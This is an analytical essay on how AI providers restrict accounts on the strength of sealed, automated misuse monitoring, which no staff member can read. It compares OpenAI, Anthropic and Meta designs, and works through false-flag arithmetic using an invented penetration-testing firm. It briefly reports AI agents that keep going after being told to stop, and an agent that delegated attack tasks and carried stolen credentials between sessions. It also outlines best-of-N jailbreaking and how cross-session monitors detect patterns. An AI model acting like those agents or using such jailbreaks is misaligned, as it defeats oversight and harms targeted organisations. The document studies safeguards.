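# Accountability for automated account restrictions when no one at the provider may read the evidence

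## Why some safety decisions are made on evidence no employee can read

Companies that sell access to AI models monitor for misuse and restrict accounts when they think a customer has broken their rules. A restriction can be anything from a temporary block or the loss of one model to permanent termination. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced an arrangement for business customers in which software checks the customer's content automatically and the provider's staff cannot read that content, even after an alert. This is sealed monitoring. Its limited output, such as a category of suspected misuse and a severity level, is a safety signal. A provider that restricts an account because of a safety signal acts on evidence that none of its employees has seen or can check if the customer objects.

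Suppose organisations pay a small security firm to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. A hospital group has hired the firm and signed a letter listing which systems it may attack and when. Three of the firm's testers use an AI service with sealed monitoring. Over nine days, one asks about a flaw in the hospital group's remote-login software, another asks how to keep a remote connection open, and the third asks which security products would detect it. The monitoring software links these sessions, classifies them as an attack in preparation, and sends the provider the alert "cyber misuse, high". The provider cuts off the firm's access. It has seen neither the session records, which are in the firm's own cloud storage and encrypted with the firm's own key, nor the hospital group's letter, which is stored with them.

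The case is invented, but penetration testing inherently resembles an attack. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Permission separates the test from a crime, but the software may never have processed the letter that grants it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters almost the same pattern as an example of what the company hopes to catch: a question about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then questions about remote access or detection tools in another. The firm's alert is a false flag, meaning an alert on activity that broke no rule, but nobody at the provider is in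 a position to know that.

### The ordinary route

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual process in ChatGPT, the company's consumer service. Automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious), flag accounts or conversations for trained employees, who look at the content, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. The employees can dismiss the flag, pass it up for closer study, or find a violation. If they find a violation, OpenAI may disable the account and ban the same person's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

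OpenAI also says it wants people in this process because automated systems can pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The decision about the security firm depends entirely on intent. An employee reading its sessions might notice the client's name or a half-written report addressed to the client, and could at least ask to see the letter. Reading would not settle every such case, since a criminal can also type that he has permission.

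Human review here means that a person with authority to change the decision examines the underlying content. An employee who approves a restriction after seeing only the label "cyber misuse, high" does not meet this definition.

Even the ordinary route may not always include a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days after the community-safety statement, promises less than that statement does. It says that the team "may review flagged content" and that the company "may" notify the user of its reasons. On OpenAI's community forum, the post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* describes a cybersecurity recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security jobs. The appeal was refused with a form letter, and the recruiter concluded that nobody had read it. This is one user's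 account, and a form letter is weak evidence that no human looked, but the recruiter had no way to find out.

### Why providers give up the reading

Some customers are not allowed to let outsiders read their work. *Generative AI systems in legal practice* points out that a lawyer who enters a client's secrets into an AI service without the client's consent compromises the duty of confidentiality, because the secrets have passed to a third party. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns that providers often keep abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, even where the model itself retains nothing, and that human moderators may read those logs. It considers zero data retention (ZDR) the ideal setting for lawyers. Under ZDR, a provider promises not to keep prompts and responses after it has processed a request, subject to stated exceptions.

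Banks and drug companies have similar constraints. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of its sealed system, draws on talks with more than 100 customers. Many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they already employ people with clearance to see it. If another company also holds their data, they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the bank keeps custody of the data while Anthropic runs the detection.

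Keeping a second copy also creates the risk that somebody will steal it or that people with legitimate access will abuse it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions the surveillance company Flock Safety, which cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

The order of events suggests that commercial pressure also pushed providers toward systems in which no employee can read the evidence. From June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including from business customers who had previously had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small set of approved reviewers could read flagged content, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Axios reported that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular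 and to carry real business risk, but thought it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. In August, OpenAI previewed its sealed alternative, which the Wall Street Journal interpreted as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by 23 November, Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

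### Why they go on monitoring

Providers say they need automated monitoring even when employees are barred from reading the requests, because some misuse is invisible in any single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and in the best-of-N version the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations in the hope that one works. A single variation may look like clumsy phrasing, so the attack is easier to recognize from the whole series. Espionage and extortion campaigns also spread over many requests, and a thief using a customer's stolen login may be detectable only because he behaves differently from the customer.

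OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument about people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for ZDR customers judged each interaction separately. Connecting questions from different days requires keeping the records for a while and comparing them, and software has to make the comparison if no employee may do so.

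The provider's employees cannot read the content, but its software still processes it. Under OpenAI's design, the records either stay on infrastructure that the customer controls or are stored on OpenAI's machines, encrypted under a customer-managed key. The customer controls this key, and OpenAI cannot decrypt the stored records without it. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to restrict the account.

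The ban on human review has exceptions. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material go to manual review even under Zero Data Retention. For records that OpenAI stores itself, the same documentation rules out human review "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI also reserves the right to move some customers to Safety Retention, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. None of these exceptions helps the security firm, since its sessions contain no such images and its provider hasn't notified it of a move to Safety Retention.

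Anthropic concedes that a person who looks at a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". It therefore sends the flags to the customer, whose own staff can check them. For a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, this may well be better than the old arrangement, because the bank knows its staff and its business. It does much less for a customer who is itself under suspicion. The security firm's director can read the nine days of sessions, compare them with the hospital group's letter and see at once that the alert is wrong, but this is not human review in the strict sense because the director has no authority to restore the account.

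The firm can show its records to the provider. This is consented disclosure, where the affected party chooses to reveal its own records to the provider or another reviewer to appeal. OpenAI names it as the way to contest a decision or explain legitimate activity. The choice is uncomfortable for a penetration tester because the records describe security holes that a hospital group may not have fixed yet.

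### What it takes to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test this arrangement. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, an audit office or a single superior. The actor has "an obligation to explain and to justify" its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is part of the definition because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone does not qualify, since a provider could publish a great deal about its monitoring without answering to any particular forum.

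Bovens was writing about European public authorities, and a private company's duty to explain itself is less obvious. But his definition includes obligations taken on voluntarily, such as an audit. An appeals process that a provider chooses to set up could therefore count, provided that somebody in it can really question the decision.

When the provider is the actor, the firm, or later a court, may ask why the firm lost its access. The provider can explain part of the decision by producing the alert, the date, the policy and the name of whoever approved the restriction. But it can't justify the restriction, because it would have to point to something the firm did, and it does not know what the firm did. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who starts his description of accountability with "establishing facts", and all the provider knows about the firm's conduct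 is that the software raised an alert.

Questioning then fails for the same reason. However the forum phrases its question, the provider can answer only "cyber misuse, high". The forum can still judge whether the provider was entitled to trust its software, or whether it should have asked the firm before cutting it off, but it cannot determine from the provider's evidence whether the firm was preparing an attack. A forum with the power to make the provider reopen the account or pay for the damage keeps that power when the evidence is sealed, but it lacks a sound basis for using it.

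The accused user has the evidence, but no one at the provider may read it. This reverses the usual dispute over secret evidence, in which an authority holds a file that the accused may not see.

### What is hidden, and from whom

"Hidden evidence" can mean that someone cannot see the content (what the testers typed and the model answered), the rule (which pattern of activity counts as misuse, and how severe it is), or the reasoning (how the classifier got from that content to this alert). It matters just as much who cannot see it.

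| | Provider's staff | The firm | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Hidden | Visible in its own records | Hidden unless the firm hands it over or the law compels it |
| Rule | Visible to those who maintain it | Published policy visible, detection thresholds hidden | Hidden unless the provider discloses it |
| Reasoning | Hidden beyond category and severity | Visible only as far as the firm's alert explains it | Hidden beyond what the provider or the firm can pass on |

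The provider has a respectable reason to hide the rule, because a list of thresholds would be very useful to people who probe safeguards. But hiding it means that a customer like the firm can read a published ban on cyberattacks, agree with all of it, and still not know which combination of questions got it flagged.

A classifier's hidden reasoning matters far more under sealed monitoring than on the ordinary route. An employee who reads a flagged conversation does not need to know why the classifier flagged it, because she can form her own view and give reasons for it. When no employee can read the conversation, the classifier's reasoning is the only reasoning there is, and customers may not get much of it. OpenAI promises them "full alerts", but the term doesn't make clear how much an alert explains. A related OpenAI product warns customers when an AI agent may have moved or destroyed data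 without being meant to. Its documentation includes a field for the reason, but the text is based on the type of error, so it adds little about the particular event, and the field is empty for ZDR requests.

The regulator is in the worst position because it has neither the firm's records nor the provider's knowledge of the rule. Ordering the provider to produce the conversations would be useless where the provider has no key to decrypt them. The regulator also has to trust that the provider's employees cannot read the conversations. When OpenAI previewed its system, The Next Web observed that no outsider could yet check the claim that the software traces patterns in conversations that nobody at the company reads. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, but the paper describes a design and does not prove which program is running.

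Engineers have tools for that narrower problem, although none can distinguish a penetration test from an attack. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement that identifies the software running inside a TEE. A commitment is a cryptographic value that fixes a piece of data, so that when its owner reveals the data later, others can check that it has not changed. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its inputs.

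## What the deployed systems detect, report and restrict

When a company says that none of its staff can read a customer's text, it may mean that they are technically unable to or that a rule forbids it. In the first case, the text is encrypted with a key the company doesn't have, or there is no record of it. In the second, the company could retrieve the text but has promised to keep its staff from reading it, and may log access to identify anyone who does. If the software flags a customer by mistake, a company bound only by its own rule could ask the customer for permission to read the text the software analyzed, while a company that is technically unable to read the text depends on what the customer is able and willing to provide.

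Exemptions from human review are older than sealed monitoring. Microsoft already let approved Azure OpenAI customers use modified abuse monitoring, which exempted their prompts and responses from human review. OpenAI offers a control of the same name that keeps customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, which are otherwise kept for up to 30 days. In exchange, the customer must make sure its own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) control keeps content out of the same logs and also stops some features from saving responses.

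Automated checks run even on ZDR traffic, one interaction at a time. When OpenAI previewed its new system, it described the safety signal as similar to what its existing systems already produce, so a classifier's label could lead to action against a ZDR customer even before the 2026 systems. The new systems let one label cover much more conduct. If a label covers a single request, the customer can look up that request and see what went wrong, but a label for a pattern across nine days and three employees leaves the customer with far more to search.

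### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. At the time, it was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout in September. Its developer documentation now lists two versions of PSP among the data controls for business customers. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web.

The version called ZDR with PSP requires the customer to set up storage it controls and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI's software uses the content stored there to compare related interactions. It looks for misuse by people and for AI agents that continue after their user has told them to stop.

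The other version is Private Retention with PSP, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off. The choice is not entirely the customer's, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If the logs contain only that, they might include the security firm's question about remote access but not the harmless session in which a tester summarised the hospital group's letter.

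OpenAI's statements about who could read these logs don't quite match. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to content on its servers and that its staff would have no copy. That design would support the claim that staff cannot read the logs. The documentation for Private Retention describes the logs as encrypted without naming the key holder, and refers readers to a technical white paper for more. It also makes an exception for human review that the law requires, which would be of little use to a court if OpenAI could not decrypt the logs. The documentation by itself therefore supports only the weaker claim that staff are not allowed to read them.

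Even the stronger claim covers only stored records. Withholding the key from employees protects those records in storage, but in practice a model needs readable text to answer a question, and so does the software that compares conversations. Whether an engineer could read that text while the software is running depends on how OpenAI has isolated the computer that runs it.

Moving a customer under serious suspicion to Safety Retention would end sealed monitoring for that customer, but OpenAI has to give notice first, so the change seems to apply only to future use. If so, nobody could read the nine days of activity that led to the security firm's alert, although a reviewer might work out from the firm's next job that it is paid to test systems.

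### From OpenAI's signal to a restriction

According to OpenAI, the signal can help determine "whether enforcement is necessary". OpenAI does not specify in the announcement whether a person or a program makes that decision. A person would have only the category and severity to base it on, and whether that is enough for a lawful decision depends on European and British law.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who use GPT-5 and later models, gives the most concrete account of what happens next. Classifiers sort an organisation's requests by risk. If the organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The guide does not mention PSP, so customers cannot tell from it whether an alert about several days' work leads to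 the same steps. A week's warning would give the security firm's director time to find the sessions and send in the hospital group's letter, while an immediate cut-off could leave the firm without its tools in the middle of a job.

OpenAI can also restrict one person instead of a whole business, which affects fewer bystanders. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach a coded identifier to each of its users, and where OpenAI has high confidence in a violation, it blocks that identifier from its models completely. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", even if it later accepts that the flag was false. The guide mentions suspicious biological and chemical activity as the current grounds for such blocks, so a penetration tester would not be blocked for now, but it says the criteria may change.

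Customers appeal by consenting to disclosure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges of such designs, along with incidents and software updates.

How easily a customer can investigate depends on what the alert contains. OpenAI has published the format of its related alerts about AI agents, which gives some idea of what to expect. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI sends the customer's server an alert number, which the server uses to fetch the alert. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields. One holds the category, which can be a potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other".

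The most useful fields are probably the request number and the response number, because the customer can use them to find the affected work in its own records. The alert has room for only one of each. That is enough when an agent has just deleted a database, but the case against the security firm rests on three people's sessions, and the director could use a single number to find only one of those sessions. Neither document mentions PSP, whose misuse alerts may have a different format. If PSP's alerts don't list every session in the pattern, the firm will have to guess which ones it needs to explain.

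This related system can also stop an agent's work, depending on how the customer's software carries a conversation from one request to the next. OpenAI can recognise and block the continuation with some methods, but with others the customer only gets the alert. OpenAI warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity and that a flag does not establish a violation. Even so, the API provides no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped. The alerts are not a complete audit history, so a customer who may want to contest one later should save it.

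### Images that staff still review

The main exception to the ban on reading covers images of possible child sexual abuse, and it also applies under Private Retention with PSP. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. It says it manually reviews images of possible abuse because US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material.

The exception limits what customer-managed keys can guarantee. OpenAI scans the image on arrival, and its software can set a copy aside for an employee regardless of who holds the keys to the stored records. OpenAI has chosen to do this for one category of content. Other flagged content never reaches an employee this way because OpenAI has configured its software not to send it, and customers have to trust that configuration or find some way to check it.

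Oddly, it also gives a customer whose medical photograph sets off the classifier more hope of human review than the security firm, which faces a less serious accusation. A person may look at the photograph and recognise the mistake, but no one at OpenAI will look at the firm's sessions unless the firm sends them in.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic began with the opposite arrangement, a 30-day retention rule. The rule has been in force since 9 June 2026 and applies to Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and their updates, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with additional safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic presented retention as a conservative step that would let it look for patterns of misuse while it offered this capability more widely. In September, it said it had seen substantial evidence of attempted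 misuse over the previous months, from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a case of misuse across sessions from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

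Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that a request to Fable 5 returns an error if the organisation has not turned on retention. A ZDR customer can turn it on for a single workspace, a separate area within its account, without changing the others. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

Anthropic states that by default "no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations", but approved reviewers may do so after a flag. This is a rule rather than a technical limit, since the company has access to the text, though Anthropic's wording makes the difference unclear. Customers can add their own encryption keys and logs that show when somebody gains access.

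This more intrusive arrangement has an advantage for the security firm, because a reviewer could open the flagged sessions, find the client's name in them and ask about the contract. The evidence would probably also outlast a slow appeal, because Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the monitoring across sessions but moves the records into the customer's cloud account. EFS has three features, each of them opt-in: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys, and review by software alone. A customer could presumably take the storage and leave human review in place, in which case the monitoring would not be sealed. Anthropic's documentation treats "Anthropic Human Review" as a setting that can be off.

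Turning it off stops Anthropic's service for processing requests in bulk from accepting new batches, and stops its service for running agents on Anthropic's infrastructure from running sessions. On the Covered Models, a customer-managed key also disables the feature that forces the model's answers into a fixed format. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

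While EFS was in development, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention, so for a few months some customers were subject to neither the 30-day rule nor its replacement. This suggests that the company considers knowledge of the customer a partial substitute for monitoring. It doesn't show that the rule was unnecessary, since Anthropic may have picked customers it had good reason to trust.

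EFS entered public beta in November. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic for stolen logins and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. When it detects a threat, according to Pogorelec, it creates a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can fetch from its cloud storage or load into the software it already uses to track security alerts. A Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. For a large bank with a security department, this is routine. Help Net Security points out that the design feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers, and a firm with a handful of testers may have nobody free to look up the conversations.

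Pogorelec also reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. For stored records, this is a technical limit if the customer has turned on its own storage and keys, with the same reservation as at OpenAI about what happens while the software is reading. However, an organisation quoted in Anthropic's announcement says that its members helped to define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", and the announcement does not list those conditions. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged content for up to two years "even with ZDR" in place. The documentation counts EFS as one of its data arrangements but does not make clear whether Anthropic can also keep flagged content under EFS. If it can, Anthropic could again hold a copy of a conversation after it is flagged.

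Anthropic specifies even less about what happens to the account. The flags go to the customer, and Anthropic says "their people take it from there". In the announcement, Anthropic does not say whether it receives a copy of the flag, whether it may restrict the account because of one, or how a customer would appeal. It promises that the three options will not change rate limits, but this does not rule out restricting a flagged account.

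Anthropic may not have handed enforcement over to its customers. If it had, a customer planning an attack would receive the only warning about it. Anthropic must either receive some signal that it has not described, or rely on choosing its customers carefully and on the separate safeguards that block individual requests. A customer deciding whether to depend on EFS would need to know which, and should ask for the answer in its contract.

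Security firms can also seek approval in advance through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose work with fewer interruptions. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two business days. The programme requires data retention, according to Anthropic, so a ZDR customer has to set up a separate workspace for it. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, Anthropic requires EFS instead. Approved users may still face refusals and blocks. Anthropic would know from the approval that the firm does penetration testing, which is useful context for an alert, but not that this hospital group had hired it.

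On Bedrock and on Google's own version of the service, the cloud provider operates the EFS safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. A Bedrock customer, for example, may have to find out whether to complain to Anthropic or to Amazon.

### Meta's Incognito Chat

In Incognito Chat, which Meta announced on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, no report reaches the provider. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), which Christakis co-wrote, describes how it works. Before sending anything, the user's phone uses remote attestation to check that the TEE is running a version of the software that Meta has publicly logged and outside auditors have reviewed. The phone then sends each encrypted request through a relay that another company runs, so Meta's gateway receives it without learning who sent it. The TEE decrypts the request, produces and encrypts an answer,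 and deletes the content from its memory.

Moderation takes place inside the TEE. Meta has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and separate classifiers can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. The user receives a message declining to help. Meta sets the classifiers' threshold, but its other systems never receive the prompt, the classifiers' output or the refusal.

A user who repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards temporarily stops receiving responses. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* argues that software can impose this block inside the TEE too. It does not explain how the block would persist, given that the TEE deletes its data after each request and the gateway does not know who the user is. The block may therefore well apply only to the open chat.

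Nobody at Meta knows that such a restriction has happened, so an employee could not confirm it to the user, let alone justify it. The user has little evidence of it either, because the chat disappears on exit. Users can report a message, which a person at Meta can then read, but the analysis does not describe this as a way to appeal against a block. Still, a consumer temporarily blocked from a chat loses much less than a firm that loses access to the tools it works with.

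Detection is weaker as a result. Meta's classifiers may miss ambiguous requests and attempts to build up to a harmful request over many exchanges, as classifiers do elsewhere. Because Incognito Chat keeps nothing from one chat to the next, the software also cannot compare questions asked in different chats. The security firm would therefore have no nine-day pattern to explain, but a criminal group could plan a real attack across several chats without setting off an alert. The image exception hardly applies, because Incognito Chat accepts only text.

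OpenAI also has a team working on TEEs. Its job advertisement says the team uses them to keep users' data "private, even from OpenAI", and mentions features for private inference (running a trained model to produce an answer) in ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's Private Inference pilot dates from November 2026. A TEE could protect the content while the model is working, which encrypted storage does not. It would not determine what happens after an alert. Software inside a TEE can keep its findings inside, as Meta's does, or send out a category and a severity, which the provider then uses to cut off the customer.

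### The systems side by side

With all three EFS options turned on, the arrangements compare as follows.

| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic: 30-day rule | Anthropic: EFS | Meta: Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Customer's infrastructure | OpenAI's infrastructure | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud account | Nowhere after the chat ends |
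| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer in the August design; documentation names no one | Provider, unless the customer adds its own | Customer | User's phone and the TEE, for a short time |
| What the software checks | Related interactions | Related interactions, from flagged content and a sample | Up to 30 days of requests | A rolling window of traffic | The current chat |
| What leaves the automated check | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Same | Flagged content, to approved reviewers | Safety Case without prompts or responses | An encrypted answer or refusal |
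| Who receives the alert | Customer and OpenAI | Customer and OpenAI | Anthropic | Customer; a copy to Anthropic is neither promised nor ruled out | Nobody |
| Who can restrict | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Customer, for its own users; Anthropic's role unstated | Software in the TEE, temporarily |
| Appeal | Customer shares its records | Customer shares its records | None in the retention policy | None in the announcement | None described; users can report a message |
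| Can staff read the content? | No for stored records, except flagged images | Not allowed unless the law requires it, except flagged images | Allowed for approved reviewers after a flag | No for stored records; effect of the two-year reservation unclear | No, if the TEE works as designed, unless the user reports a message |

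## How often such decisions are wrong and what a human reader would add

When a provider receives the alert "cyber misuse, high" about the security firm, the chance that the alert is right depends on both the quality of the classifier and how many customers are misusing the service. If very few are, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent accounts, because there are so many more of them.

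### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its software detects 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then correctly flags 95 accounts and wrongly flags about 1,000, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers. These numbers are hypothetical. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a detection rate or a false-flag rate when it announced its sealed system.

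The general formula is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given guilt into the chance of guilt given a flag. If p is the share of accounts that misuse the service, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, then:

share of flagged accounts that are guilty = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.0001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.001, about 8.7% of the flags would be right. That share depends heavily on p, which the provider can't observe directly. With 1,000 misusers instead of 100, it would be about 49%, and with 10 it would be less than 1%. Misuse may well be rarer among banks and law firms than on a consumer service that almost anyone can join. If so, a classifier that does tolerably well on consumer accounts would be wrong in a much larger share of its flags on business customers, even with the same d and f.

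Innocent customers also do not all face the same false-flag rate. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic classes penetration testing as "high-risk dual use" because it imitates an attack. Software that sees only the sessions will flag an honest tester far more often than an accountant. If it flags 60% of honest testers and 95% of criminals who ask the same questions, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt (by d/f) only about 1.6 times for a tester, compared with 950 times for an ordinary account in the example. The provider therefore learns little from the alert about the security firm except that the firm does security work.

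If a human reader then opens all the flagged accounts, clears 90% of the false flags and confirms 95% of the true ones, about 100 innocent accounts and 90 guilty ones remain flagged. The share of correct flags rises from 9% to about 47%, and 900 innocent customers avoid restriction. But the reader has to look through the conversations of about 1,000 innocent customers and mistakenly clears five misusers. Slightly more than half of the accounts the provider restricts are still innocent.

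### Why a second classifier may not replace the reader

A provider without human readers could run a second classifier over the flagged accounts. If the second classifier had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would repeat only about one of the 1,000 false flags, and 99% of the remaining flags would be correct. Under these assumptions, the second classifier would do far better than the human reader.

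Two classifiers that learned from similar examples and process the same text will tend to make mistakes on the same accounts. If the second one repeats 800 of the first one's 1,000 false flags, the share of flags that are correct rises only from 9% to 10%. The second classifier's usefulness depends on how often it flags innocent accounts *that the first has already flagged*, which can't be inferred from a low error rate across all accounts.

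The security firm's case shows how two classifiers can make the same mistake. The hospital group's letter clears the firm, but a second classifier that processes the same nine days of sessions without the letter has no more reason to clear the firm than the first one had. A human reader could at least ask for the letter. A weaker second check that used different information, such as a record that the firm had passed a vetting programme, could be more useful than a stronger one that used the same sessions.

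### Thresholds, and Apple's photo-scanning plan

Providers can also reduce false flags by requiring stronger evidence before they act. In the example, suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% but lowers detection from 95% to 70%. There would be 70 true flags and 100 false ones, so 41% of flags would be right, almost as high a share as with the human reader, but the provider would miss 30 misusers instead of five.

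Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed misuser could do and how much a false flag harms the customer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many of the blocks would be mistakes, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. A less capable model answered the blocked questions. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with a more detailed account of what was harmless, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. Accepting many false flags is much easier to defend when the customer still gets a weaker answer than when a firm loses its account.

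Apple published the reasoning behind such a threshold. In August 2021, it planned to check photos that customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. The software would reduce each photo to a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same when somebody crops or resizes the picture. In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) reported that it had compared 100 million innocent photographs with the database and found three false matches. It assumed a higher error rate, one in a million, and set the threshold at 30 matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

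Requiring multiple matches before flagging an account greatly reduces false flags. At one false match per million photos, someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one false match. If Apple had flagged accounts after a single match, 100 million such accounts would have produced about a million false flags. With a threshold of 30, even someone with five million photos, who should expect five false matches, would have about a 3-in-100-trillion chance of being falsely flagged.

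This calculation assumes that false matches are independent. They may not be in a real photo library, since a parent can take 40 nearly identical pictures of a child in the bath, and whatever causes one to match may cause the others to match too. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about the photographs in Apple's test and that the hash might not work the same way on all kinds of image.

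Apple planned two further checks after the threshold. Its servers could decrypt match results only above 30 matches, and could then open only low-resolution copies of the matching photos. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Apple would then have applied a second, independent hash, chosen to catch innocent pictures altered to fool the first. Finally, employees would have looked at the copies, and Apple would have disabled the account only if they confirmed the match. Apple needed this last step because it could not inspect the database, which came from child-safety organisations and might have contained innocent images. Both hashes would have matched such an image, and only a person would have noticed that it was innocent.

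Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after protests from privacy and security experts and dropped it in December 2022, so nobody found out whether it would have met its error target in practice. Still, Apple had published the target and a threshold, and the plan included review by a human reader.

OpenAI uses thresholds too, for models with strong hacking abilities. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer once suspicious activity passes "certain thresholds", which it does not specify. It warns that this may occasionally affect legitimate security research. Customers who want their access back before a seven-day period ends have to contact support.

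Counting alerts protects a penetration tester much less than counting matches would have protected the owner of a photo library. The security firm's 30 suspicious requests all come from the same job, so they are not independent. If the software mistakes the first day's work for an attack, it will probably make the same mistake on each of the next eight days, and the provider will take the repetition as confirmation.

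### What the published figures count

Real error rates are much harder to find than hypothetical ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The reversals were 0.4% of the bans and 11% of the appeals, but neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong.

The share of bans reversed on appeal is probably too low an estimate of the error rate, because the two would be equal only if everyone whom Anthropic had wrongly banned appealed and won. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal. Some owners may not have known they could appeal, and others may have opened an account with a competitor. If one in ten of the wrongly banned appealed and half of those succeeded, 42,000 reversals would imply 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7% of all bans.

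Dividing by appeals may instead overstate the error rate, because people who appeal are not typical of people who lose their accounts. An innocent person who depends on the service has more reason to appeal than somebody who loses one of hundreds of spam accounts. The 11% could also be too low if reviewers reject good appeals without studying them. A reversal does not always mean that the original decision was careless. If the security firm won its account back by sending in the hospital group's letter, the provider would be correcting a mistake that it could not have seen from the sessions.

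The totals also mix different kinds of ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country and breaking the terms of service as grounds for a ban, alongside repeated misuse. A change in that mix could explain why bans rose almost eightfold from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's other figures for that earlier period, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The proportion of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed between the two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled from about 3%. That increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became better at admitting them.

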